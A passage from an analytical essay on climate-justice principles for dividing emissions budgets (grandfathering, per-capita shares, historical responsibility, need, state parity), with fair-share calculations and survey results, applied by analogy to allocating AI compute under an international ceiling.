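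He then applies the same argument to the atmosphere. Early industrialisers used part of its capacity to absorb gases, which at first harmed nobody. When the spare capacity ran out, the commons should have closed, with existing users keeping their shares and newcomers buying from them. Bovens admits that the argument is close to laughable in this bare form, but he asks why people who find it at least somewhat persuasive for land should find it worthless for emissions.

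One possible reason to reject claims to the atmosphere based on past use is that nobody can fence it off as a farmer can fence off a field. Bovens answers with the example of a fishing lake, where nobody can fence off the fish either. The community gives each boat a quota based on its earlier catches, so past use still supports a claim, though in a different form.

A more serious difficulty is that countries went on emitting long after the harm began. Bovens compares them to fruit growers who discover too late that their orchards are draining a shared water source. He thinks the community would ask more of the large growers and might turn newcomers away, but would not give every resident an equal share of the water. He notes that the European Union considers how far each economy depends on fishing when it sets fishing quotas, and does not equalise the catch per head.

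The harm also falls on third parties, such as the people of Tuvalu, and not mainly on other would-be emitters. Bovens illustrates this with imagined farmland whose expansion would spoil the countryside for people in a nearby city. The authorities could stop farms from expanding without breaking up existing ones.

Caney, whom Knight quotes, says grandfathering "seems perverse" because it gives the largest rights to the rich countries that have polluted most and the smallest to the poor ones that have polluted least. Bovens accepts much of this. If Americans emitted a hundred times as much per head as Indians when the commons should have closed, he says, it would border on moral madness to fix that ratio for ever. He contrasts emissions with licences for pleasure boats on a crowded lake. Someone who cannot get a boat licence can take up another hobby, but a country that cannot industrialise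 stays poor. He therefore holds that Locke's conditions still apply after the first acquisition, though less strictly, and that a serious breach can cancel a right. Bovens ends by weighing past use alongside rectification for emissions after the harm began, equality, development needs and the avoidance of waste. Shares would start unequal and converge, roughly as under contraction and convergence. Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, rejects even this Lockean argument and tries to defend grandfathering on grounds of luck instead.

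Locke's account of property fits chips better than gases. An owner can lock the door of a data centre, so the argument doesn't need the comparison with a lake. Chips under a compute ceiling would closely resemble the farms outside the city, which are lawful private property subject to a limit that protects other people. If governments agreed on a ceiling before anyone built the most dangerous systems, they would also be closing the commons at roughly the right time, so there would be less past excess to rectify.

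Locke's condition that enough be left for others is harder to meet. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, under rules it has changed several times, so China's holdings are smaller than its companies were willing to pay for. This weakens the American claim to existing holdings, just as a farmer has a weaker claim to a large plot if armed men kept his neighbour off the commons while he fenced it. If country A's stock of compute also makes country B less secure, B is worse off as soon as A acquires it, and on a strict reading A never met Locke's condition. A defender could reply that ordinary wealth also makes a country stronger, and that nobody thinks this alone cancels property rights. This reply seems right for most commercial computing, but doubtful for a stock large enough to decide a military contest.

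Locke's rule against waste would at least exclude chips sitting in warehouses. This matters because a government that expected grandfathering would have a reason to let its companies stockpile chips before the baseline date.

The larger problem is that chips, unlike land, are not permanent, so a claim to a chip eventually ends. A company that bought a chip in 2025 has a claim to that chip, and perhaps to compensation if a treaty forces it to switch the chip off early. Grandfathering would also give its country a right to replace the chip in 2030 and again in 2035, which the purchase did not include. Governments could respect the owners' investment almost in full by letting every existing chip run until it failed and dividing only the replacements by some other rule. The Lockean argument is therefore stronger for existing chips than it ever was for emissions, but it gives very little support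 to a lasting national share. Even the claim to existing chips belongs to the companies that bought them, some of which keep their chips in other countries.

### Grandfathering as protection against sudden loss

Knight defends grandfathering on grounds of welfare rather than property rights. He argues that people with high emissions usually suffer more in cutting to a given lower level, because they have built their lives around energy. Suppose there are two equally rich people, High and Low. High emits 10 tonnes, Low emits 5, and their combined emissions must fall to 10. Equal shares would require High to cut 5 tonnes and Low to cut nothing. Knight would give High 6 tonnes and Low 4, so that High cuts 4 and Low cuts 1. He expects this to reduce the total loss of welfare.

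Knight's version is moderate because past emissions are only a pro tanto reason for a larger share, which means that stronger reasons can outweigh them. A poor person should usually get more than either High or Low. Knight suggests that if Poor had to share 10 tonnes with only one of these two rich people, the split might be 6 for Poor and 4 for High, or 7 for Poor and 3 for Low. High would get one tonne more than Low because of past emissions. Knight argues that people who want to maximise welfare, equalise it, help the worst off or bring everyone up to an adequate level can mostly accept this reasoning, since High's losses matter to some degree on each of these views.

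Knight applies it to Australia and Germany, which had similar incomes in 2009 but emitted 18.2 and 9 tonnes per head. A limit of 6 tonnes for both would require Australians to cut emissions by 67 per cent and Germans by 33 per cent. He proposes limits of 8 and 4 tonnes instead. He puts the German cut at 44 per cent, but a fall from 9 tonnes to 4 is 56 per cent, the same as the Australian cut. His example is therefore plain grandfathering between the two countries, and less moderate than he seems to have intended.

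One objection is that people have no claim to protection for habits they should have known were wrong. Knight answers that individuals seldom choose the car-dependent towns they live in, and that the harm from their driving is remote and hard to see. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, similarly argue that people in rich countries can permissibly expect to keep emitting at high levels, though with major qualifications.

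The argument is weaker for compute, mainly because countries can adjust faster. Suburbs and power stations last for decades, whereas a country can shrink its stock of chips by buying fewer replacements. People have also had much less time to arrange their lives around AI. If the ceiling is high enough that no country has to cut its compute, there are no transition losses to consider.

Applied to compute, the argument also favours the wrong people. Knight cares about the welfare of individuals, and the individuals who depend on a data centre may live anywhere. If a hospital in Kenya relies on a service that runs in Virginia, switching off the chips harms Kenyan patients, yet grandfathering gives the extra allowance to the United States. A rule that protected users would keep the service running without necessarily enlarging America's share. Between rivals, grandfathering does a further harm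 that Knight had no reason to consider. An extra chip for A takes a chip from B, just as an extra tonne for High takes a tonne from Low, but it also leaves B weaker relative to A. The argument therefore supports only a transition period of several years under a low ceiling.

### Equal shares per head

Two Indian environmentalists, Agarwal and Narain, wrote *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991) in response to a World Resources Institute ranking of emitters that placed several developing countries near the top. They called the idea that India and China should share the blame for warming an example of "environmental colonialism". They pointed out that the two countries had more than a third of the world's people but used far less than a third of its resources. They also asked whether, if rich countries merely stabilised their consumption, India had already lost its quota of the atmosphere.

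Agarwal and Narain's alternative depends on who owns the earth's natural capacity to absorb gases. Suppose the world emits 100 units and oceans and forests absorb 50. A country with 20 per cent of the people emits 12 units. If countries share the absorbing capacity in proportion to their emissions, this country gets 6 units and has an excess of 6. If they share it by population, the country gets 10 and has an excess of 2. According to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, the population method cut China's share of the problem from 6.4 per cent to 0.57 per cent and raised developed countries' share from 52.6 to 67 per cent. Agarwal and Narain also wanted tradable permits, so that countries above their allowance would pay those below it.

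The moral premise is common ownership. Agarwal told Multinational Monitor (1994) that the environment belongs to everyone and that countries should share it by entitlement and liability, as most societies do with other things. Rasmussen (2025), in *The Themis Mechanism*, starts from the same premise but replaces permits with payments. For each inhabitant, a country would pay a set price for every tonne its emissions per head are above the members' average, or receive that price for every tonne they are below it. With an average of 5 tonnes and a price of $20, a country at 15 tonnes would pay $200 per inhabitant and one at 2 tonnes would receive $60. Rasmussen applies this only to future emissions and leaves past ones for a separate settlement.

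The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein objected in 2009 that equal shares per head are a crude way to help the poor. Population is only loosely related to poverty, so a populous middle-income country gains far more than a small, much poorer one. The permits also go to governments, which may not pass the benefit on to their citizens. Posner and Sunstein argued that rich countries could redistribute wealth more effectively by other means if they wanted to, and doubted that the United States would accept a treaty that cost it so much.

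Caney objects from the opposite direction, since he favours global equality. He argues that egalitarians want people to have equal packages of goods overall, which does not require an equal share of every item. Common ownership does not require this either. The deep seabed, ocean fish, Antarctic minerals, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum are all plausibly common property too, so at most each person should have an equal share of their combined value.

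He adds that people want emission permits only for what the permits let them do. Suppose one person may emit a tonne and another only 0.75 tonnes, but the second has more efficient equipment and gets the same energy from the smaller amount. The second person has lost nothing that matters. A defender of equal permits might answer that some goods need their own rule, and Caney considers the best-known example, the vote. A citizen with two votes has a higher standing than a citizen with one, and no amount of money makes up for the difference. He thinks emission permits are more like restaurant meals, which don't need their own rule.

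The premise of common ownership mostly fails for chips, because particular companies designed, made and bought them. It is more plausible if a treaty divides a tolerable level of risk, because everyone would bear part of the danger from the most powerful AI systems and nobody has a prior claim to impose it. Even then, by Caney's reasoning, people should share the benefits and dangers fairly overall, and equal chip counts are only one way to do that. A country without data centres could instead receive money or cheap AI services from abroad. Better software would also let a country do more with a small stock of chips, just as efficient equipment lets it do more with a small emissions permit.

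Military power limits how far cash or services from abroad can substitute for compute. A rival can cut off those services in a crisis, and cash does not protect a country against an adversary with ten times its computing capacity. In this respect compute resembles the vote more than emissions do, which is some reason to give it a rule of its own. This does not imply that the rule should be based on population, because the standing at stake is that of states, and a state's exposure to attack does not rise in proportion to its population.

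Posner and Sunstein's worry about governments is more serious for compute than for emissions. An official who diverts the proceeds of emission permits leaves citizens poorer, but one who controls a national stock of chips can use it to watch them. A larger share of compute, granted in the name of the people, could therefore leave them less free.

The shortage of suppliers weakens the rule again, because a poor and populous country could not use most of its allowance. If the treaty permitted trade, the country could sell the surplus, which would turn the allocation into a transfer of money. Rasmussen's payments would transfer money more directly, from countries with more chips per head than average to those with fewer. Bangladesh, for example, could receive money without being allocated several hundred thousand processors that it was not about to install.

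### Historical responsibility

Under the polluter-pays principle, countries that have emitted more in the past should now do more or receive less. The argument for it is that whoever makes a mess should clean it up, which most people accept. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, finds the principle appealing but an incomplete account of who should bear the burden.

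The best-known objection is excusable ignorance. A Manchester mill owner in 1850 could not have known that coal smoke would warm the planet, and it seems harsh to blame him. He is also dead, so the burden would fall on people who did not burn his coal. Defenders of the principle reply that liability need not imply blame, since courts sometimes make people pay for damage without proof of fault. Bovens similarly distinguishes culpable emissions from those that merely exceeded a fair share, and the latter may call for rectification even if nobody knew at the time. Defenders add that ignorance does not excuse emissions in recent decades. Knight dates a good general understanding of climate change to the 1990s, and a large part of all carbon dioxide emissions came after 1990.

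For the older emissions, many writers apply the beneficiary-pays principle. It holds that people in early-industrialising countries should give something back, even though they did not cause the harm, because they inherited roads, universities and capital that fossil fuels helped to build. Critics reply that without the industrial revolution different people would have been born, so nobody now alive is better off than they would otherwise have been. They also doubt that people owe anything for a benefit they did not request. Defenders can reply that the inheritance came at other people's expense, and that keeping all of it while those people suffer the damage is unfair regardless of who would otherwise have been born.

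Two objections to holding countries responsible for past emissions, that many of the emitters are dead and that they did not know the harm they were causing, do not carry over to compute. Most of the world's AI chips are only a few years old, and the companies that bought them still exist. Those companies also cannot claim to be unaware of the risks. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

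But the premise about harm also doesn't apply to compute. Running a chip in 2024 did not reduce the amount of compute that can be used safely in 2034, and most of that computation was harmless. There is no cumulative total from which to subtract a country's past use, so the formula that Chinese researchers proposed for carbon has no direct counterpart. If an AI system did cause damage, the victims would have a claim against its developer or operator, which is a reason for liability law but not for reducing a whole country's chip allowance.

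The argument from benefit carries over to compute in a changed form. Early buyers acquired their chips lawfully, so they did not profit from a wrong in the way the climate argument assumes. But a treaty limiting compute would make their head start more valuable. Suppose country A trained its best models before the limit took effect, and country B now lacks the compute to catch up. A benefits from a restriction that both must obey, so B can fairly ask for something in return, such as access to A's models or a larger share of new chips for some years. B's claim is based on the treaty's effect and does not require A to have done anything wrong. The claim is also temporary, because models go out of date.

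### Need and capability

Agarwal and Narain complained that the Washington ranking put too much emphasis on methane from rice fields and livestock, compared with carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In 1993 the American philosopher Henry Shue turned this kind of complaint into a principle by distinguishing subsistence emissions, such as those from growing and cooking food, from luxury emissions, such as those from taking a second holiday. Shue argues that a treaty should not make the desperately poor restrain their emissions so that people living in luxury need not restrain theirs.

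The distinction does not yield exact shares. Caney notes that needs differ, since some people live in colder places or depend on medical equipment. The share of the emissions budget that basic needs would use depends on how high the threshold for those needs is, how much energy comes from non-fossil sources, and how much the world can safely emit. If the threshold is high and alternatives are scarce, meeting everyone's needs might take the entire budget. Shue himself stresses that emissions are necessary for a decent life only because societies have not invested enough in other energy. Caney sees this as a reason to guarantee people energy rather than emission permits. A defender of subsistence emissions can accept that and still insist that people get permits until they have other energy.

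The need for compute is less direct than a family's need for cooking fuel. It would have to come from services such as medical diagnosis, flood warnings and public administration, which probably take few chips compared with training the largest models. If these services required one H100-equivalent for every 10,000 people, the world's 8.2 billion people would need about 820,000, or 5 per cent of the stock in early 2026. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the stock would be left over. The conflict that worried Caney, in which basic needs exhaust the budget, is therefore unlikely to arise. Need can justify a minimum for every country, but it cannot settle how to divide most of a compute ceiling.

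A permit alone would not secure even the minimum, because a poor country already has far fewer chips than any plausible limit would allow and lacks money, electricity and a willing seller. Need therefore supports a duty on richer states to supply chips or services. Bovens discusses a case from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick in which every well in a district runs dry except one. Nozick thinks the owner may not charge whatever he likes if his well survived by luck, but perhaps may if it survived because he looked after it. The few firms that can make advanced chips resemble the careful owner, since their position came from decades of investment. On Bovens's reading, harm to others does not by itself cancel the careful owner's right, although the defence weakens once heirs take over the well. This argument would protect the firms' property and perhaps their high prices. It is less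 clear that the firms' good management entitles their governments to stop them selling a small number of chips to a foreign hospital system.

The capability principle, that richer countries should make the larger effort, carries over to compute if the effort consists of money. It is harder to apply if the effort consists of giving up chips, because the countries most able to pay for AI infrastructure are often also the ones able to use it. A chip does little good in a country without reliable power or engineers, so someone who wanted to maximise the benefits of a limited stock might favour GDP-based allocation, which gives richer countries more.

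Knight's discussion of welfare gives the standard answer, that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. This is hard to dispute for dollars, but for chips it depends on who can run them and who receives the results. On these grounds, the best arrangement might put most data centres where power is cheap and guarantee poor countries access to the services. The location of the chips would then show very little about who benefited. That would not reassure China or the United States, since each could suspect the other of using the chips for military purposes.

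### Equal shares for states

The United Nations Charter of 1945 bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members and gives each one vote in the General Assembly. A rule of equal national shares would apply the same idea to a limited resource. Few people have defended it for emissions, because it ignores population. Tuvalu has about ten thousand inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so each Tuvaluan would receive over a hundred thousand times as much as each Indian. The rule would also reward countries for dividing, since Czechoslovakia, for example, would have roughly doubled its total allowance by splitting in two.

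The objection rests on a view about whose claims ultimately count. Caney distinguishes people who assign the basic right to emit to individuals from people who assign it to states. Individualists think a state holds rights only on its people's behalf, so a rule that ignores population makes no sense to them. Knight shares this view and treats national allowances as a practical way to be fair to individuals. The usual reply is that states sign treaties and answer for breaking them, and that small states need protection from large ones. This explains equal votes and equal legal status reasonably well, but not equal tonnes of carbon, because demand for heating, transport and food grows with population.

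The argument for equal national shares gets stronger when applied to compute, more so than the argument for any other rule, because relative power matters here. If country A has 60 per cent of the chips and country B has 40, B faces an adversary with one and a half times its capacity, however many people live in either country. Only an equal division leaves neither behind. An individualist can accept this, since citizens of both countries have an interest in not living under a rival's threat, and equal shares for the two states may protect that interest better than equal shares per head. The argument is partly prudential, because it appeals to terms that two governments that distrust each other could both accept, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear arms.

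However, equal chips do not guarantee equal capability. If A's software gets twice as much out of each processor, a 50–50 split leaves B well behind, and inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missile launchers. Alliances can also create an imbalance. If every country gets one share, five allies together hold five times as much compute as a single rival.

The argument for parity therefore carries over to compute for two rivals or two blocs, but parity fails as a rule for nearly two hundred states. Even between two rivals, it fixes only the ratio of their shares. They could hold 45 per cent each, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else, or 20 per cent each, leaving 60 per cent.

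## Calculated fair shares of emissions, and how far they depend on the assumptions

Researchers have calculated a "fair share" of the world's remaining greenhouse gas emissions for almost every country. If emissions since 1850 are counted, the United States used up its share decades ago. China's share can be positive, zero or negative, depending on choices that look like technical details. Campaigners have cited these figures in lawsuits against governments, including cases against Sweden and 32 other European states. Researchers disagree about whether grandfathering belongs in the calculations.

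### From a principle to a number

A fair-share calculation starts with a temperature limit and a probability of staying below it, which together determine how much the world may still emit. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated that from 2020 the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, or 1,350 billion tonnes for an even chance of 2 °C. The researcher then picks one or more indicators, such as population or income, sets weights if there are several, and decides whether past emissions count and, if so, from what year.

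Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Fairness and Growth*, apply a single principle to 162 countries. Their rule, equal cumulative per-capita budgets, is close to the one that Chinese researchers put forward around 2009. For each year from 1850 to 2022, Hale and colleagues work out what a country would have emitted if everyone in the world had emitted the same amount, and subtract what it actually emitted. The sum over all years, Dᵢ, is a credit if positive and a debt if negative. If pᵢ is the country's share of world population from 2023 to 2050 and R is the remaining world budget, its fair share is

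sᵢ = pᵢ × R + Dᵢ

If a budget of 500 billion tonnes is divided equally per person, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people gets 25 billion tonnes. If that country has already emitted 100 billion tonnes more than an equal share, subtracting the excess leaves it with −75 billion. Even if it stopped all emissions tomorrow, it would still have to remove carbon dioxide from the air or pay for cuts elsewhere to get back to zero.

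The United States has a strongly negative remaining share, as do Russia, Canada, Australia and parts of Western Europe. Most poorer countries still have some of their share left. Hale and colleagues then ask whether this is enough for them to reach, by 2050, the average income that advanced economies had in 2022. If income and emissions stay linked as they were in the past, the unused shares would cover only 17 per cent of what other countries owe or would still need. If every country had the technology of advanced economies, the figure would be 38 per cent. With the 2 °C budget, these figures rise to 82 and 157 per cent, so whether the unused shares are enough depends largely on the temperature limit.

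Two details of the method favour countries that industrialised early. Hale and colleagues discount past emissions by 2 per cent a year, because older gas has partly left the air and newer technology is cleaner. A tonne emitted in 1950 counts about a quarter as much as one emitted in 2022. They also divide up the 500 billion tonnes from 2023, although that figure dates from the start of 2020 and the world had used roughly a fifth of it by 2023.

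### Sharing out warming since 1850

Counting only carbon dioxide understates the contribution of countries with many cattle, because it leaves out methane. In *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions*, Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the warming from all the main greenhouse gases between 1850 and 2050 among 195 countries. Each country gets a share in proportion to its projected population in 2050, minus the warming it had caused by 2021. In three variants, they raise or lower the population share by up to half before this subtraction, according to GDP per head, the government's borrowing costs, or the country's past sales of fossil fuels.

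Under the basic version, with budgets set for a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, 86 countries had used up their budgets by 2021. South Korea still had 52 per cent of its budget in 1990 but had used it all by 2006. India had 77 per cent left in 2021. China's budget ran out that year, though it would have some left under a 2 °C limit. The United States was among the first countries to exceed its budget, and a 2 °C limit makes little difference to its result.

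The choice between the four versions matters less to the United States than the decision to count past emissions, because all four subtract the same past emissions and the country has already far exceeded its share. The total carbon dioxide budget for 1.5 °C is about 3,000 billion tonnes, of which 282 billion remained after 2021. The United States will have about 4 per cent of the world's people in 2050, which entitles it to about 120 billion tonnes, but it has already emitted more than 400 billion from fossil fuels alone. Halving its entitlement would add about 60 billion tonnes to its overshoot.

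China's calculated emissions budget is close enough to zero that smaller choices can make it positive or negative. China has about 18 per cent of the world's population now but will probably have about 13 per cent in 2050. Using today's population instead of the 2050 projection would add roughly 150 billion tonnes to its budget, more than half of what the whole world had left. China also gets a smaller budget when borrowing costs are used to measure ability to pay, because its government can borrow cheaply.

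### How the start year moves the American and Chinese shares

Li and colleagues find that the start year affects national results more than any other choice they test. A simpler calculation with rounded figures shows how. Between 1850 and 2022, the world emitted about 1,750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, of which the United States emitted 425 billion and China 260 billion. Between 1990 and 2022, the figures were about 970, 180 and 215 billion. The calculation assumes that 500 billion tonnes can still be emitted, that population shares stay at today's 4.2 per cent for the United States and 18 per cent for China, and that past emissions count in full.

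| Rule | United States (billion tonnes left) | China (billion tonnes left) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cumulative per-capita, from 1850 | −330 | +145 |
| Equal cumulative per-capita, from 1990 | −120 | +50 |
| Equal per-capita, ignoring the past | +20 | +90 |
| Grandfathering, from 2022 emissions | +70 | +155 |

Starting in 1990 instead of 1850 improves the American position by 210 billion tonnes and worsens the Chinese one by 95 billion. The usual argument for 1990 is that earlier emitters did not know their emissions were harmful. Discounting earlier emissions has a similar effect to a later start. In Hale and colleagues' results, all countries' debts total 282 billion tonnes, which is less than the United States alone owes in the first row.

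China gets slightly more under grandfathering, the rule most generous to current polluters, than under any other rule in the table, because it now produces about 31 per cent of these emissions with 18 per cent of the world's people. It gets almost as much under the rule hardest on historical polluters, so a Chinese negotiator who cared only about tonnes would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

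Smaller countries' fair shares also depend on the assumptions. *Climate justice and a fair allocation of national greenhouse gas emissions* (Azar and Johansson, 2024) gives the example of Sweden. Under equal cumulative shares, Sweden's target is compatible with 1.5 °C if emissions are counted from the mid-1990s or later, but the country has already used up its budget if they are counted from the 1970s.

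### Whether grandfathering counts as a fairness principle

Li and colleagues exclude grandfathering because they do not consider it a basis for an equitable distribution. Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) make the fullest legal argument for excluding it in *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*. They compared the fairness claims in 168 national pledges under the Paris Agreement with principles of international environmental law, such as sustainable development and common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). They found that historical responsibility, emissions per head and GDP per head were consistent with these principles. They rejected grandfathering because the 1992 climate convention recognises that rich countries' emissions are high and that poor countries' emissions may need to grow. They also cite the common-law maxim that nobody should profit from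 their own wrong.

The argument is a good reply to a government that claims the convention's equity clauses support grandfathering. It does not show that the law forbids states from agreeing to grandfathered limits, as industrialised countries more or less did at Kyoto. Rajamani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their principles are not formally binding. They also keep equal per-capita shares, although they find no direct basis for these in environmental law and rely on human rights instead. Because the argument relies on environmental treaties, it would not by itself rule out grandfathering in an agreement about chips.

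Removing grandfathering from the calculations is also difficult. Rajamani and colleagues collected results from more than 40 studies, dropped those that relied heavily on grandfathering or on least cost, and took a range for each country. The top ends of these ranges add up to 63 billion tonnes in 2030, while a 1.5 °C path allows about 23 billion. They therefore set every country's allocation 72 per cent of the way down its own range, which leaves the United States with roughly zero emissions in 2030.

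Azar and Johansson converted the results into tonnes per person and found an unintended pattern, in which China, Australia, Canada and Saudi Arabia get two to three times as much per person as India or Ghana. The 20 countries with the highest emissions per person in 2010 get an average of 7.5 tonnes, against a world average of 2.8. Azar and Johansson suspect that the filter did not remove all grandfathering. This is plausible because Rajamani and colleagues themselves say that almost all the models start from a country's historical emissions.

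Grandfathering can enter fair-share calculations through gradual transitions to other principles. In *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries*, Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) criticised a 2017 study led by the climate researcher Yann Robiou du Pont that had used grandfathering as one of five approaches to equity. That approach alone gave Americans nine times as much per head as Indians. Two of the other four began with grandfathered shares and moved slowly to their own principle, so grandfathering determined how nearly half of the remaining emissions budget was divided.

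Grandfathering accounts for that much of the total, despite being temporary, because most emissions come early in the path, while its weight is still high. Suppose world emissions fall in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over 30 years, and the weight on grandfathering falls from 1 to 0 over the first 20. Countries then receive about 310 billion of the 600 billion tonnes by grandfathering. If the limit stayed at 40 billion tonnes a year for all 30 years, the same transition would cover only a third of the total. Robiou du Pont has since reached a similar view. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that paths starting from present emissions reward past inaction, and do so more with each update. It proposes applying the equity principle at once.

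In *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 16 effort-sharing studies and judged that ten presented their results as neutral. They object to averaging grandfathering with a guarantee of basic needs, because they see no meaningful middle ground between protecting the advantages of the rich and protecting the poor from going without.

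Researchers still have reason to calculate what grandfathering gives. Governments argue for it, a few philosophers defend moderate versions, and readers need the figure to see how much a country gains from the rule. Ives (2025), in *Calculating countries’ fair shares for addressing climate change*, includes it among five principles in an interactive tool, where users can compare the results and test their own intuitions. Listing grandfathering separately avoids the bias that Kartha and colleagues found, which comes from blending it into a single "fair" number.

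### Muller's preference-score compromise

Muller signed both Kartha and colleagues' comment and Dooley and colleagues' review, but in 2001 he had proposed his population-weighted vote as a way to blend grandfathering with equal per-capita shares. He thought people could defend either rule in good faith. He imagined a firm dividing a small quota of driving permits between two employees. Arthur can only afford a house far from the office, while his better-paid colleague Bert lives within walking distance. Giving Arthur most of the permits is reasonable, although it also rewards the person who drives more. The example shows that people can support grandfathering without being greedy, but the case for giving Arthur more rests mostly on his poverty. If he were rich and simply liked the countryside, Muller thinks equal shares would be the better rule.

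The vote requires the parties to agree on which proposals are defensible. Under Jean-Charles de Borda's scoring method, each party gives 0 points to the proposal it likes least, 1 to the next, and so on. These points are multiplied by the party's population to give the weights in the average. Countries cannot gain votes by merging or splitting up, because their total population stays the same.

He assumed that every region would prefer the rule that gave it more. Regions with 4,900 million people gained from per-capita shares, and regions with 1,591 million gained from grandfathering. The weights are therefore

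4,900 / 6,491 ≈ 0.75 for per-capita shares, and 1,591 / 6,491 ≈ 0.25 for grandfathering.

His model capped world emissions in 2020 at 31.4 billion tonnes. The compromise share is 2.9 billion tonnes for the United States (0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 7.1) and 6.1 billion for China (0.75 × 6.7 + 0.25 × 4.4).

| Rule | United States, 2020 (billion tonnes) | China, 2020 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per-capita | 1.5 | 6.7 |
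| Grandfathering (1995) | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Equal cut in emissions per dollar of GDP | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Preference-score compromise | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The third rule, adapted from a World Resources Institute proposal, multiplies a country's past emissions by its economic growth, so it is grandfathering with a bonus for fast growth. Compared with the compromise, it gives China slightly more and the United States nearly twice as much. If those two governments bargained alone, they might well agree on this rule, at the expense of the least developed countries, which get less than under plain grandfathering because their economies grow more slowly.

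Muller's weights also depend on which rule gives each country more, and this changes over time. On 1995 data, China preferred per-capita shares, but it would now get more from grandfathering. If China alone changed its ranking and his population figures stayed the same, the weight on grandfathering would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. This would benefit Americans, even though the change in China's interests has nothing to do with the fairness of either rule.

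### What the calculations can settle

Calculations can show that a set of national claims is inconsistent. The 63 billion tonnes at the top of Rajamani and colleagues' ranges is almost three times what a 1.5 °C path permits, so governments cannot all choose the principle that suits them and still meet the limit. Applying one rule to every country also exposes selective arguments. A government that wants to count only emissions after 1990 has to accept the effect on other countries' shares as well as its own.

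Fair-share calculations can show which countries gain from each assumption. Li and colleagues expect countries with a long industrial history to favour late start years for counting emissions, and populous poor countries such as India to favour allocation by population. In *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025) find that disagreements about principle matter most in the near term, while the temperature limit and the treatment of gases other than carbon dioxide have more influence on a country's allowance later. Their estimate of the international payments needed in 2030 ranges from $0.5 trillion to $7.4 trillion.

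Averaging more studies does not show which principle is right, because the average depends on which principles researchers chose to model and how much weight each one gets. Azar and Johansson therefore prefer simple methods, which let a reader see whether each principle raises or lowers a country's share and argue about it. In the rough calculation above, counting emissions from 1850 instead of 1990 lowers the United States' share by about 210 billion tonnes. Whether Americans alive today should accept that reduction is a question about inherited responsibility that better records of nineteenth-century coal use would not answer.

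## Surveys and experiments on which sharing rules people and negotiators prefer

Americans and Chinese people asked to choose between rules for sharing the cost of climate policy mostly pick ones that are cheap for their own country. But when researchers ask about each rule separately, large majorities in both countries accept equal shares per head. The two results are compatible because a person can accept several rules and still prefer one.

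### What people would pay to get their preferred rule

Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues surveyed 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities at the end of 2009 for *A Fair Share* (2010). They asked respondents to assume that countries had agreed to cut world emissions by 60 per cent and only had to divide the cost. Each respondent then chose between two options four times. Each option combined one of four rules with a yearly cost to the respondent's household, so one choice might be between the historical rule at $240 and the current-emissions rule at $168. Respondents also saw how much of the world's cost each rule would put on groups of similar countries.

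Carlsson and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much more a household would pay each year for a given rule than for the average of the four rules. A negative figure means households would pay to avoid the rule.

| Countries pay according to | Cost share of the group with the US | American households | Cost share of the group with China | Chinese households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 42% | +$22 | 40% | −$154 |
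| Income | 47% | +$9 | 29% | +$90 |
| Emissions per head above an agreed level | 55% | −$22 | 38% | −$78 |
| Past emissions | 67% | −$9 | 18% | +$141 |

Chinese respondents ranked the rules exactly by their cost to China, preferring the least costly. Americans ranked them nearly by their cost to the United States, but disliked the per-head rule more than the historical rule, even though the historical rule would have cost their country more. Chinese respondents also cared more about the choice of rule. They valued their favourite rule at almost $300 a year more than their least favourite, about three times what they would pay for the 60 per cent cut itself. For Americans the difference was $44, compared with about $340 for the cut. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that some Chinese respondents under-reported their incomes or doubted that the government would collect the money.

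The rule that Americans liked best, under which countries pay for cuts in proportion to their current emissions, is close to grandfathering. Suppose A emits 60 units and B emits 40, they must halve the total, and a unit costs the same to cut everywhere. A then pays 60 per cent of the cost, which covers 30 of the 50 units of cuts. That leaves A with 30 units and B with 20, as grandfathering would. The survey, however, presented the rule as a duty on countries that are "currently a larger part of the problem", which sounds much fairer than a right to keep polluting.

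Payment according to income ranked second in both countries, and Carlsson and colleagues see "some faint hope" of compromise in this. It was also the second-cheapest rule for both countries, so self-interest explains the agreement just as well as a shared sense of fairness does. A rule can still be a good basis for a deal if it is nobody's worst outcome.

The self-interest in these answers is national, not personal. Each option stated what the household would pay, so a respondent who cared only about money could have compared the two prices and ignored the rules. Respondents may have believed that what suited their country was fair, or they may have repeated arguments from their own government, which in China had long stressed historical responsibility, but the survey cannot separate these explanations. National cost alone cannot explain the differences within the United States, where the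 gap between the best and worst rules was $79 for Republicans and $29 for Democrats. In China, members and non-members of the Communist Party did not differ significantly.

Education did not reduce the bias. University-educated Americans would pay $34 for the current-emissions rule, while other Americans would pay $16, perhaps because graduates read the cost figures more accurately.

### Choosing a rule without knowing one's country

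Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, found a similar national bias in what American and Chinese students considered a fair division of the burden. They also disguised the problem and the countries to learn what students thought was fair when they could not tell which side was theirs. The title refers to the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people choose principles of justice as if they did not know their position in society.

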